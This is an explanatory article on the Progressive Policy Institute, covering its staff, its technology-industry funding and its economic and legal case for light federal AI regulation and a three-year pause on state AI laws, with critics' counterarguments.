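# The Progressive Policy Institute and its position on AI regulation

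## The institute, its staff and its funders

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) is a centrist Democratic think tank in Washington, D.C., with offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. It publishes on technology, trade, schools, health care, housing, energy and defence. Its best-known position on AI is that Congress should set national rules light enough to leave companies room to experiment. In June 2025 it called for a three-year pause on state AI laws.

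### From the Clinton years to the present

The Democratic Leadership Council, a group of Democrats who wanted to pull their party toward the centre, founded PPI in 1989 as a source of policy ideas. Will Marshall, who had helped start the council in 1985 and was its first policy director, became the institute's founding head. The politicians around both bodies called themselves New Democrats and formed the party's centrist, market-friendly wing in the 1980s. Bill Clinton became their most successful member. In 1992 Marshall edited *Mandate for Change*, which PPI offered as a blueprint for Clinton's first term. During the 1990s the institute took part in debates over trade, globalization and welfare reform.

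The institute's reputation as Clinton's "idea mill" comes partly from its own description of itself. The phrase appears in the Progressive Policy Institute's staff biography *Will Marshall*, and InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, repeats it, citing that biography. Outside journalists describe the institute similarly. Politico called it center-left and a "policy incubator" of the Clinton era in a February 2026 article that PPI reposted as *Marshall in Politico* (2026).

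PPI is still a centrist group within the Democratic Party and still argues with the party's left. In 2020 it took in the Neoliberal Project, now called the Center for New Liberalism, which has more than eighty local chapters. Within a week of the November 2026 midterm elections, Marshall published an article in USA Today about the winners he thought Democrats should build their 2028 campaign around.

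Marshall is PPI's president. Lindsay Mark Lewis is its chief executive officer, according to the staff list on Progressive Policy Institute's *People* page and the biography Progressive Policy Institute's *Lindsay Mark Lewis*. *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, by PPI's communications director, O’Keefe (2026), also calls Lewis the CEO. Some reference works, however, give Marshall both titles. PPI's tax filings list Lewis under the older title of executive director. Lewis previously worked in political fundraising and was national finance director of the Democratic National Committee in 2005 and 2006.

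### Four terms

**Light-touch regulation** means having few, general rules that mainly target proven harms and leave firms free to experiment. It is a matter of degree, and someone who favours it may still want fraud and discrimination laws to apply fully to AI.

**Federal preemption** occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress can set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the national rule, or a floor, which lets them add stricter requirements. It can also impose a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not pass or enforce certain laws. A moratorium blocks the states even if Congress has not yet set any rule of its own, which is why people who would accept a federal AI law sometimes oppose one.

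**Ex ante rules** bind firms before anyone has shown a harm. For example, a law might require every seller of hiring software to test it for bias before the first sale. The AI Now Institute's *Corporate Power* favours such rules for large technology companies, presenting them as a way to prevent harm that antitrust enforcement addresses only after it occurs.

**Ex post enforcement** takes place after a violation. In the hiring software example, a regulator or a rejected applicant would sue after the tool had discriminated. This approach spares makers of harmless products the cost of compliance, but it lets some harm happen first. Much of the dispute over PPI's position is about how large that harm could be and whether a court could repair it.

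### Who writes the technology policy

Michael Mandel, who makes PPI's economic argument for light regulation, has been its chief economist since 2010 and a vice president since 2021. He earned a doctorate in economics at Harvard, taught at New York University and then spent twenty years at BusinessWeek, the last nine as chief economist. His curriculum vitae (Mandel 2024) lists innovation, regulation and growth as his specialities. One of his long series of papers, *Investment Heroes*, tracks corporate capital spending. Another estimates how many jobs mobile apps support, and by 2024 it covered Europe and 18 countries, from the United States to Vietnam.

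Since 2010 Mandel has also been president of South Mountain Economics, a consulting firm that studies new occupations and industries. Its published work includes reports on the technology sectors of New York, London and San Francisco, and a 2014 report that used LinkedIn data. Mandel's CV lists the firm's reports but not its clients, so it does not show whether technology companies pay for any of the work.

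Andrew Fung, who wrote the paper that called for the pause on state laws, is a senior economic and technology policy analyst, according to his Progressive Policy Institute biography. He previously wrote about AI, 5G and antitrust at the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank. He and Mandel co-wrote the 2024 edition of *Investment Heroes*.

Diana Moss, vice president and director of competition policy, covers antitrust. The Progressive Policy Institute home page still listed her under that title in June 2026. Her subject overlaps with Fung's on the question of whether a few large companies will control AI.

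Two former staff members cause some confusion about who speaks for PPI. Caleb Watney was its director of innovation policy and wrote about European technology rules there in 2021. Progressive Policy Institute's *Big Tech and Antitrust; Independent Workers; ESG; Fiscal Health and Education* (2020), a July newsletter, lists Alec Stapp as director of technology policy, and he was still publishing with Mandel at PPI in June 2021. They later founded the Institute for Progress, a separate think tank that also works on innovation. FAS's *Caleb Watney*, a profile on the Federation of American Scientists website, lists Watney as co-founder and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress and PPI as a past employer. Neither man was on PPI's staff list in July 2025.

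A paper that Watney or Stapp wrote at PPI is fair evidence of what PPI published at the time, but the Institute for Progress's publications on AI are not evidence of PPI's view, even where the two institutes agree.

### Fellows on Capitol Hill

Like other think tanks, PPI briefs officials and writes op-eds. It also places policy fellows in Congress, where they work with two groups of House Democrats, the New Democrat Coalition and the Blue Dog Coalition. The New Democrat Coalition is the larger group and descends from the same movement as PPI, while the Blue Dog Coalition is more fiscally conservative. Both groups will matter more in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses.

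On August 27, 2026, PPI extended the practice to AI by naming Astri Kimball Van Dyke a senior fellow for AI policy and placing her in the office of Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has been studying for a degree in machine learning while in office. PPI says it is the first think tank to put an AI policy fellow directly in a congressional office. According to O'Keefe, Van Dyke will work on how Congress can build the technical knowledge and legislative capacity "to aid and regulate the development of AI". The announcement contains no bill or list of demands, but in it Van Dyke says that "state legislatures aren't waiting for the federal government", which is also the starting point of PPI's case for national rules.

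Van Dyke served in the Obama administration, for a time as deputy counsel to Vice President Joe Biden, and then spent 12 years at Google, where she last led the global competition policy team. Competition policy at Google largely involves responding to antitrust cases and to laws aimed at large platforms. Her time there gave her expertise useful to an office that must judge such laws, but she gained it working for one side of the debate. In announcing her appointment, PPI disclosed her years at Google but did not say who pays for the fellowship.

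### What the tax filings contain

PPI is the trading name of the Third Way Foundation, a charity. Cause IQ's *Progressive Policy Institute (PPI)*, a profile in a commercial database of nonprofits, lists both names under one tax number. The legal name can cause confusion because Third Way is a different centrist Democratic think tank, and some donors support both.

The charity has grown quickly but unevenly. ProPublica's *The Third Way Foundation Inc*, a collection of its tax returns, puts revenue at $905,960 in 2010, $3.9 million in 2019 and $11.1 million in 2024. Contributions made up 87% of the 2024 figure, and most of the rest was investment income. In 2020 PPI took in $13.7 million and spent $3.8 million, and its net assets rose from under $0.9 million to $10.8 million. Since then it has had a financial reserve that it lacked in the preceding decade for which figures are available.

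Spending also rose, from $7.6 million in 2023 to $10.9 million in 2024. Part of the increase was Marshall's pay, which went from $255,000 to just under $1.1 million. ProPublica gives no reason for the one-year jump, which could have an ordinary cause such as deferred pay.

None of these figures identifies a donor. American charities must publish their returns, but they may keep contributors' names out of the public copy. In the Fast Company article *Facebook, Google, Amazon are ramping up their secretive influence campaigns in D.C*, Perez and Zelina (2019) reported that PPI does not publicly disclose its donors. In the Media Bias Fact Check rating *Progressive Policy Institute (PPI)*, Huitsing (2024) marked the institute down partly for a lack of financial transparency. The site's ratings are one editor's judgement and carry little weight alone, but this one agrees with the Fast Company article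 about PPI's lack of transparency.

### Which technology companies pay

PPI keeps its donor list private, so evidence of its funding has to come from the donors. Some companies publish the names of groups they support, and foundations and trade associations report grants in their tax returns.

The best evidence about PPI's funders in 2025 concerns Google and Amazon. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists the politically engaged groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its American policy team. It lists "Third Way" and "Third Way Foundation" separately. The second is PPI's legal name, so the entry almost certainly means PPI, although Google does not give its public name. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists PPI among the organizations that its public policy office paid $10,000 or more that year.

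The evidence that Meta funded PPI in 2025 is weaker. Meta's political engagement page lists PPI among third-party groups that it "worked with in 2025" and adds that it sometimes supports such groups' events, but does not state that every group received money. Perez and Zelina reported that Facebook (now Meta), Google and Amazon all donated to PPI in 2018.

Exact amounts given to the institute are available only for trade associations. InfluenceWatch took one from the tax returns of NCTA, which represents cable and internet companies, and another from those of the Consumer Technology Association.

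| Giver | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | Not published | Google |
| Amazon | 2025 | $10,000 or more | *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* |
| Google, Facebook and Amazon | 2018 | Not published | Perez and Zelina |
| NCTA | 2018 | $100,000 | InfluenceWatch |
| Consumer Technology Association | 2018 | $30,000 | InfluenceWatch |

InfluenceWatch may be off by one year in dating the two trade associations' grants, because its figure for PPI's total income in "2018" matches the 2017 return in ProPublica's collection. The two grants together come to about 3% or 4% of PPI's revenue in either year. The Amazon figure is even less informative, because $10,000 would be less than 0.1% of PPI's 2024 revenue, while the true payment could be many times larger.

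PPI also receives money from outside the technology industry. In the same year as the two trade associations' gifts, the drug makers' association PhRMA gave PPI $50,000, and Mandel writes regularly on drug prices. The largest grants listed by Cause IQ, which gives no dates for them, have no obvious tie to AI: $1.25 million from the Big Tent Project Fund for general purposes, $300,000 from the Walton Family Foundation for a project on schools, and $175,000 from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation for work on the federal budget. Nobody outside PPI can say what share of its income comes from technology companies, so the evidence does not support calling it "funded by Big Tech" without qualification.

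### Does the money shape the advocacy?

The critics' case has come mainly from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates large technology companies. In August 2021 it released a database of at least 771 groups that Google, Facebook and Amazon said they had funded since 2015. PPI was among the 58 that had taken money from all three. The project's *Working the Refs* alleges that many of the 58 "provide reliable cover to Big Tech companies", and uses PPI as its first example. PPI had opposed calls to break up the companies, criticized the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust report, which found that they abused monopoly power, and testified in their defence at legislative hearings. A spokeswoman said in Campaign for Accountability's *New Searchable Database Shows Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* that the companies were "betting they can use their endless coffers" to buy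 support across public debate.

Two years earlier, Perez and Zelina had drawn a similar connection between the 2018 donations and a March 2019 PPI blog post that attacked Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to break up large technology companies.

The payments and the advocacy are both documented, but the claim that one caused the other is an inference. Another plausible explanation is that companies give to people who already agree with them. PPI came out of a market-friendly movement in 1989. Mandel was publishing on regulatory reform there in February 2011 and testified to Congress on cutting red tape in July 2012, when the institute's yearly revenue was about $1.4 million. The watchdog's database begins only in 2015, so there may have been earlier gifts, but PPI's general outlook is clearly older than any technology donation on record.

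Being on a company's list is also poor evidence of loyalty to it. Google's 2025 list includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress as well as the Federalist Society. The lists are not perfectly reliable records of payment either. The Future of Music Coalition told the Tech Transparency Project that Google kept naming it after the funding stopped in 2016.

Even if PPI did not change its views for money, as this rival explanation holds, the money still matters. Amazon tells its shareholders that support for outside groups will "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests". A company can do that by helping a sympathetic institute publish more and hire more people, without changing what any paper says. Funding may also affect which subjects the institute avoids, which is very hard to detect from outside.

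Funders sometimes put direct pressure on think tanks. New America, a left-leaning institute with large donations from Google, forced out its Open Markets team in 2017 after one of the team's scholars urged regulators to act against Google and Amazon. Neither set of critics describes such pressure at PPI.

Neither of them printed a reply from PPI either. Perez and Zelina did obtain one from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that took money from the same companies. It said it keeps its scholars from knowing who its donors are. The companies say they do not agree with every position of the groups they support. It is not publicly known whether PPI has a barrier like the American Enterprise Institute's. The question matters more now that a former Google competition executive holds a PPI post in a congressional office while Google funds the institute. No evidence ties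 Google's money to that post. PPI could settle most of the question by publishing its donors, the amounts they gave and any conditions on the gifts.

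## The economic case for light regulation of AI and data

PPI's case for light regulation is mainly a case about growth. Mandel has written most of it, over more than a decade, and it rests on four premises:

1. Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, has grown fast in digital industries and barely at all in physical ones such as construction, manufacturing and farming.
2. AI can raise it in the physical industries.
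3. Doing so takes heavy private investment and freedom to experiment.
4. Heavy or accumulating rules deter both.

### Slow growth in the physical industries

The fullest recent figures come from *The Physical AI State of Play*, a September 2026 brief from the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI). American construction output per hour has fallen 8% over twenty years, while output per hour across nonfarm business has risen 40%. Construction prices rose 117% from 2005 to 2025, while prices in general rose 58%. PPI calculates that construction output, which is below its 2005 level, would be 30% above it if construction prices had risen at the general rate and spending had been the same.

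The price and productivity figures are not independent evidence, though, because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. An index that misses quality improvements will therefore overstate inflation and understate productivity. Still, the Aspen Institute (2025) noted that most measures of construction productivity are flat or declining, so the stagnation is probably not an artefact of one index.

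Mandel (2025), in *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors*, used data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to compare average productivity growth in three industries by decade:

| Decade | Manufacturing | Crops and livestock | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2003 | 4.6% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 2003–2013 | 2.2% | 1.8% | −1.3% |
| 2013–2023 | −0.6% | −1.1% | −0.2% |

Manufacturing grew fast until 2003 and farming fairly fast until 2013, so an industry can make physical things and still grow quickly. PPI blames construction's troubles on little research into equipment, strict land-use rules and a lack of economies of scale. For manufacturing, it lists Chinese competition, tariffs, stagnant wages and regional gaps. Land-use rules are the only regulation of business on either list, and a light AI law would not change them.

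### What AI has done there so far

Physical AI means software that lets robots, vehicles and machinery perceive their surroundings and act in them. PPI's evidence for it comes mostly from single machines or sites. A robot called WLTR, supervised by one worker, lays 108 square feet of brick an hour, about as much as five bricklayers. Bedrock Robotics, a start-up that fits sensors to excavators, has completed a supervised autonomous excavation on a 130-acre site. ABB and Nvidia claim that their factory simulator cuts costs by up to 40%.

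None of this has yet raised output per hour for an industry. PPI admits that physical AI "has yet to show clear effects on productivity or labor markets" and that nobody can be sure when, or if, a sharp upturn will come.

Mandel himself gives a good reason to expect delay. He points out in the toolbox paper that when a drug company uses AI to produce marketing presentations faster, its clinical trials still cost as much and take as long. Speeding up one step leaves the next bottleneck in place. By the same reasoning, a robot that does the work of five bricklayers is of little help to a builder who is waiting for a permit.

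In August 2026, Mandel was still cautious about the returns from AI. He wrote in *The Next Phase of the AI Revolution* (Mandel, 2026) that AI had clearly transformed how software is written, but that most executives outside coding were dissatisfied with what they got for their money. The premise that AI can lift the physical industries is therefore a plausible forecast, supported by some promising machines.

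### The money and the forecasts

Investment is much easier to document. In *Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, and Microsoft Lead $403 Billion Surge in U.S. Investment*, Mandel and Fung (2025) estimated that the top 25 companies invested $403 billion in the United States in 2024, 23% more than the year before. Nonresidential investment as a whole grew 5.3%. A month later, in the toolbox paper, Mandel reported that six technology companies had spent $180 billion in the first half of 2025, mainly on AI buildings and equipment, and compared this with $29 billion for the motor vehicle industry in all of 2023. The comparison is loose because the first figure is the companies' total capital spending, while the second covers only investment in American states.

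Spending has since risen well above those figures. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The central scenario in a Brookings paper has $10.3 trillion invested in American AI infrastructure from 2025 through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*.

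AI requires heavy investment, but that doesn't show that rules are holding investment back. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) counted more than 700 state AI bills introduced in 2024 and 26 states with AI laws by spring 2025. Fung also expected five technology companies to spend over $240 billion in the United States in 2025, more than double their spending two years earlier. Investment was therefore growing quickly during the same period in which states were introducing these bills.

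PPI could fairly reply that most of this money goes into computing capacity, and that a rule on hiring software gives a company little reason to cancel a data center. Any damage would fall on small firms that build AI applications, and the experiments they abandoned would not appear in capital spending. But PPI does not count those experiments either.

The money also has not reached the industries that PPI most wants to change. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reported an analyst's finding that the decline outside AI was "worryingly broad-based". About six months later, Singhal, Kortis and Mischke (2026), in *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom*, wrote that AI had yet to reshape investment across the broader industrial economy.

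Fung relies on two forecasts of AI's economic benefits from the first half of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise global GDP by nearly $7 trillion over ten years, and McKinsey estimated that it could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the forecasters may have underestimated the technology. The gains measured so far are modest. A European Investment Bank report found that firms which adopted AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no adverse effect on employment. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, warns that output per hour also rises when firms produce the same amount with fewer hours of work. If the recent improvement in US productivity fades,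 counting on it could add about $2.2 trillion to federal borrowing over a decade.

Investors are betting on something larger. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter observe that the biggest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. They calculate that the investment projected through 2027 implies a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This estimate is evidence of what investors expect and how much they could lose.

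### Pebbles in a stream

Mandel's argument against heavy regulation predates his work on AI. Mandel and Carew (2013), in *Regulatory Improvement Commission*, defined **regulatory accumulation** as "the natural buildup of regulations over time" and argued that rules cost more together than the sum of their individual costs. They compared rules to pebbles thrown into a stream, where one does nothing but enough of them make a dam. Rules also conflict with each other. A safety standard favours a heavier car and a fuel standard a lighter one, so designing for both costs more than meeting either alone. Finally, managers who face too many rules focus on compliance at the expense of new products, and may obey the rules most likely to bring an inspector rather than the most important ones.

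By their reasoning, if two rules cost $10 million each and the interaction between them costs another $10 million, the total is $30 million, but an agency that assesses each rule separately will record $20 million. The problem could grow quickly as rules are added, because *n* rules form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two rules form one pair and ten rules form 45. Evidence is needed to determine how many of those pairs actually clash.

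The example leaves out the benefits of rules, which can also reinforce each other, as those of seat belts and airbags do. Mandel and Carew quote a federal estimate that major rules from 2001 to 2011 brought benefits of $141 billion to $700 billion a year, at a cost of $43.3 billion to $67.3 billion. Interactions between rules would have to more than double the highest cost estimate for it to reach the lowest benefit estimate.

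Their remedy was a Regulatory Improvement Commission. The president and congressional leaders of both parties would appoint its members, who would take suggestions from the public and assemble a package of 15 to 20 rules to repeal or fix. Congress would then vote yes or no on the whole package and send it to the president. The design addresses a weakness in the current system, in which agencies review their own rules one at a time and have little reason to admit mistakes. Members of both parties sponsored versions in 2013 and 2014, but neither became law. The Progressive Policy Institute was still proposing the commission, modeled on the process for closing military bases, in March 2019.

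Mandel did not present this as deregulation. In his Senate testimony, *Toward a 21st Century Regulatory System*, Mandel (2015) called deregulation as such "rarely the right answer", because consumers and workers rightly see rules as protection. The idea also applies only partly to AI, because the commission would cut back old federal regulations, whereas the AI rules that worry PPI are new and come mostly from state legislatures. The accumulation of rules is a good reason to give an AI law a review date, but a much weaker reason to oppose the first law on a subject.

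PPI infers the cost of AI rules rather than measuring it. Fung says that heavy-handed regulation can stifle experimentation but gives no cost figure for AI laws, and his one large estimate is for state privacy laws. Mandel and Carew concede that the effect of regulatory accumulation is "difficult to quantify". In Fortune's *The Red Tape Conundrum* (2016), Mandel said he believed regulation was partly responsible for slow growth but found it hard to put a number on it: "And God knows I've tried." Nobody can observe the economy that would have existed without a rule, which also makes it hard to prove that a rule's benefits are large.

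### Data as a source of growth

Mandel and Carew applied this argument to data in 2013, long before generative AI. They described a "data-driven economy" in which any single rule on privacy, spectrum or internet governance might do little harm, but many rules together might slow innovation. Their example was mobile health apps. Depending on its design, an app might have to satisfy a privacy law, the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Communications Commission and the agency that decides what Medicare pays for. They granted that each hurdle served an important purpose, but said that together the hurdles had slowed the growth of such apps and that some useful ones might never reach the market. Three years later, Mandel gave a hypothetical example in Fortune, asking readers to imagine the first iPhone if Apple and AT&T had needed hearings on its unlimited data plan.

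By August 2026 his concern had shifted from the free flow of data to its scarcity. He wrote that AI's first stage used the public web, but the next needs manufacturing, materials and clinical data, much of which nobody has yet collected. Companies will pay to collect it only if they can keep control of it, which he calls a form of "AI sovereignty". He again rejects "heavy-handed regulation", and points to products from Apple and from two PPI funders, Google and Amazon. But control over data is worth little without enforcement, so his argument still requires some law, at least on contracts and trade secrets.

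### Where PPI wants more government

The toolbox paper gives governors five levers:

- tax incentives for AI start-ups and data centers;
- energy policy that adds power supply and limits the effect on household bills;
- partnerships with universities, such as New York's Empire AI computing center, to which the state has committed $365 million;
- training subsidies and AI courses in technical education;
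- "extension programs" that teach small businesses to use AI, as agricultural extension has long taught farmers.

Tax incentives are the most doubtful of these policies. Mandel says that a state without a sales-tax exemption for data center equipment would attract less investment, but most states already have one. The exemption therefore moves few projects between states, while each state that offers it gives up revenue. He does cite the view that incentives pay off only when they are well designed and local circumstances are right.

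On energy, Mandel endorses something close to an ex ante rule. Indiana's utility regulator approved terms that require very large customers to commit to buying capacity for many years, post collateral and pay significant minimum charges. Without such terms, households could have to pay for power plants built for data centers that never open. Mandel also writes that "some form of regulation of AI is needed" and leaves open whether the federal government or the states should regulate it. He published this four months after his colleague Fung called for a pause on state laws.

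In April 2026, Mandel asked for more public spending. He calculated in *What America's Governors and Mayors Can Learn from China's Local-Facing Investment Strategy* (Mandel 2026) that investment by American state and local governments rose only 15% in real terms from 2005 to 2025, compared with 87% for federal nondefense investment. Returning their net investment to its 2005 share of GDP would have taken another $110 billion in 2025. Chinese provinces and cities spend about twice as much on science and technology as the central government does, and their rivalry has helped build the electric car, solar and satellite industries.

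Mandel acknowledges the costs, noting that Chinese local governments and their financing companies borrowed 16 trillion yuan in 2024 and 2025 and that almost a third of the country's industrial firms operate at a loss. His claim that this could mean $1 trillion a year in subsidies is less certain, because it assumes that half the borrowing supported industry and requires a purchasing-power exchange rate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar. At the official rate of about 7, the figure is closer to $570 billion. He advises American states to invest more and keep borrowing under control.

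The September 2026 brief adds a proposal for a refundable tax credit for small and medium-sized firms that adopt physical AI, including those that rent robots for house building or specialty crops. It also proposes setting federal safety standards for autonomous machines on job sites and restoring federal research funding to its pre-2025 level.

### Data centers

In remarks to The Atlantic that the Progressive Policy Institute reposted, Mandel said job gains from data centers should grow as businesses that use AI settle nearby, because firms making real-time decisions at scale benefit from tiny reductions in delay. In the toolbox paper, he cites a Virginia state report that credited the data center industry with about 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of state GDP a year, based on spending from before the AI boom.

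His colleague Bruno Manno reads Virginia's experience differently. Manno (2026), in *An Honest Conversation We Need About Data Centers*, writes that the centers are "not large long-term job machines", since most of the jobs come from building them. The two views are compatible only if Mandel's predicted clusters appear. A community deciding on a tax break would do better to count the permanent jobs and tax revenue it can write into an agreement. New Jersey does some of this by requiring a company to create at least 100 full-time jobs and invest $100 million to qualify for the state's AI tax credits.

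### Who gets the gains

A critic can accept all of PPI's growth figures and still object to its conclusion. Output per hour rises whether AI helps an electrician do more or lets a company do without the electrician. Companies choose between these uses based on profit. Policy that only speeds up adoption lets the firms with the most capital decide how AI is used, while workers who had no say bear the losses.

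PPI's own publications contain evidence for this view. In 2013, Mandel and Carew quoted research describing "overwhelming" evidence that losing a job causes lasting declines in earnings. They used it to argue against regulation, but it applies equally to workers whom AI displaces. A Stanford study that PPI cites found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 16% in relative terms from 2022 to 2025.

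Mandel answers with the history of online shopping. Retail sales jobs fell by 15% to 20%, but warehouses and delivery grew so much that consumer distribution overall gained a million jobs from 2017 to 2024, many of them better paid. He also notes that American software employment rose over the past year and that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.1% in July 2026, down from an average of 8.3% in 2025. These figures are evidence against a general collapse in jobs, but they do not show what happened to the shop assistants who lost their jobs, or to young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

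His better argument is that if AI makes houses and food cheaper, nearly everyone gains, and poorer households gain most because they spend a larger share of their income on them. But that depends on the physical industries, where the effect has yet to appear. If the gains stay in software and finance, the case for protecting workers directly becomes much stronger. The toolbox offers displaced workers training but no income support.

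PPI wants the government to measure how AI affects workers. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Workers Requires a Better-Funded BLS*, it notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' funding fell 13.8% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, and that the Trump administration requested a further cut of $56 million for 2026. PPI backs spending an extra $60 million a year on a modernized household survey with an online response option and better data on AI.

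## Federal AI law and a pause on state rules

How much a federal AI law would simplify matters for companies depends on whether Congress writes it as a ceiling or a floor. A bill drafted in June 2026 would give AI developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal ceiling would replace New York's deadline and make 15 days the rule everywhere, while a floor would let New York keep its 72 hours. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, cites the Clean Air Act, which sets a floor, as a model.

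In his June 2025 paper for PPI, Andrew Fung does not say outright whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state AI rules. He seems to favor a ceiling, because he objects to rules that differ from state to state, and a floor would allow those differences to continue.

### What Fung argued

Fung argues that differing state laws raise companies' costs and leave people in states without such laws unprotected. He adds that each new state law makes a federal one harder to pass, because a federal bill must settle on one approach and legislators defend the one their state chose. He bases both claims on the history of privacy law. He concludes that Congress should stop states before they pass broad AI laws and use the time to write a national one.

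His main AI example is weaker. California passed several bills in 2024, including one on watermarks, the invisible markers that identify AI-generated content. Fung reports that critics say watermarks are costly, often fail and are easy to bypass, and that the rules omit some AI systems. Those are flaws in the design of one law, and a federal law could have the same flaws. A pause would also widen the gap in protection that worries him. People in states without AI laws would gain nothing until Congress acted, and people in other states could lose the protection they had.

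Fung was responding to a budget bill that the House had passed in late May 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. PPI opposed using reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass the Senate by simple majority, for a policy that had little to do with the budget. It also objected to the moratorium's length. Fung called ten years "far too long and risky", because people harmed by AI might have no recourse if Congress never passed its own law.

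PPI instead proposed a three-year moratorium on state AI regulation, enacted through ordinary legislation, which in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate. In the press release *New PPI Report Recommends Three-Year Moratorium on State-Level AI Regulation*, Fung (2025) warned that states would otherwise lock in rules "nearly impossible to harmonize later".

Fung calls for a "targeted" moratorium in the paper's title, but the only limit he sets is its duration. He does not specify which kinds of state law it would pause. The moratorium could cover only rules for training models, or it could also cover rules on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots, which would be a very different policy.

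### The trillion-dollar estimate

Fung's one large cost figure comes from a 2022 study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. The study estimated that comprehensive privacy laws in all 50 states would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including more than $200 billion for small businesses.

The total is a projection that assumes all 50 states have such a law, though only 20 had one when Fung wrote. It covers what the foundation called out-of-state costs, which are the costs of each state's law to businesses based elsewhere. The foundation treated these costs as duplication that a single federal law would avoid. A federal floor would avoid less of the duplication because states could still add stricter rules.

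The cost of complying with many state laws depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose a firm spends $1 million complying with its first state law. If every later law costs the same, 50 laws cost $50 million. If the firm can reuse nine-tenths of the work, each later law costs $100,000 and the total is $5.9 million. Fung argues that reuse is limited in privacy because early laws in California, Virginia and Colorado differ on consent, how people opt out and whether they can sue, so a firm cannot simply follow the strictest one everywhere.

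The figure for privacy laws does not apply to AI laws. Privacy laws cover a wide range of businesses that hold customer data, whereas the state laws on the most advanced models cover only a handful of developers. The Future of Privacy Forum found that those in California, New York and Illinois also largely share the same definitions and duties, and a company can satisfy all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. A patchwork of laws on AI hiring software would resemble privacy laws more closely, since any employer that buys the software might have to comply. Nobody has published an equivalent estimate for hiring laws that PPI could cite, and Fung does not attempt one.

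### Did state laws sink the privacy bills?

Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Governor Gavin Newsom, both of California, objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and it never reached a House vote. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, was introduced in April 2024 and never left committee. Five states had comprehensive privacy laws at the time of the 2022 bill, and 18 had enacted them by May 2024.

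Pelosi's objection is good evidence for Fung's argument, because a Speaker can keep a bill off the floor. But it concerned one large state, so it is little evidence of whether the fifteenth state law matters as much as the first. She was also objecting to a limit on how strict state rules could be, and Congress could have answered her by letting California keep its stronger rules.

Both bills faced other obstacles. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, withheld her support from the 2022 bill largely because she thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 House Republican leaders opposed the second bill, and civil rights groups turned against it after its sponsors removed protections against discrimination. Fung's theory also has trouble explaining why Congress did not pass a comprehensive privacy law before 2018, when no state had one for its members of Congress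 to defend.

State laws probably made a federal privacy law harder to pass. It doesn't follow that freezing state laws would have produced one.

### Colorado and the word "comprehensive"

Fung wrote that no state had yet passed comprehensive AI regulation, which put Congress "ahead of the curve" compared with privacy in 2022. But Colorado had passed a broad AI law in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law had not taken effect by June 2025 and did not cover every use of AI, so Fung's claim can be defended under a narrow reading of "comprehensive". Still, the law was the obvious counterexample, and Fung mentioned Colorado only for its privacy law.

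Colorado has since replaced the act with one that is easier on business (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). PPI could take this as proof that the original was too burdensome. A defender of state AI laws could reply that Colorado corrected its own mistake in about two years, before Congress had passed any general AI law.

### If the pause ends with no federal law

Fung expects the deadline to push Congress to act. It might, but a pause also weakens one of the main pressures for a federal law. Companies that dislike 50 sets of state rules have a reason to accept one national set. Under a moratorium they face no state rules, so those that prefer no rules at all can wait, then ask for an extension. A three-year pause enacted in mid-2025 would now be about half over, with no general federal law in place.

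A broad pause would also have blocked state laws that proved useful to Congress. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Bullock found that parts of the June 2026 federal draft came almost word for word from SB 53. The state law gave Congress a text to work from, the opposite of the effect Fung predicts. However, neither the draft nor its successor has passed, so Fung's prediction about the final vote could still prove right.

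### The case for the states

Both Republicans and Democrats have opposed a moratorium. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 40 states and territories asked congressional leaders to reject the ten-year version, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. They argue that states can act on a harm soon after it appears. State legislators have already written rules on deepfakes, chatbots and rent-setting software, and one of them, Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York, told Pluribus News that states are "idea beds" for federal legislation.

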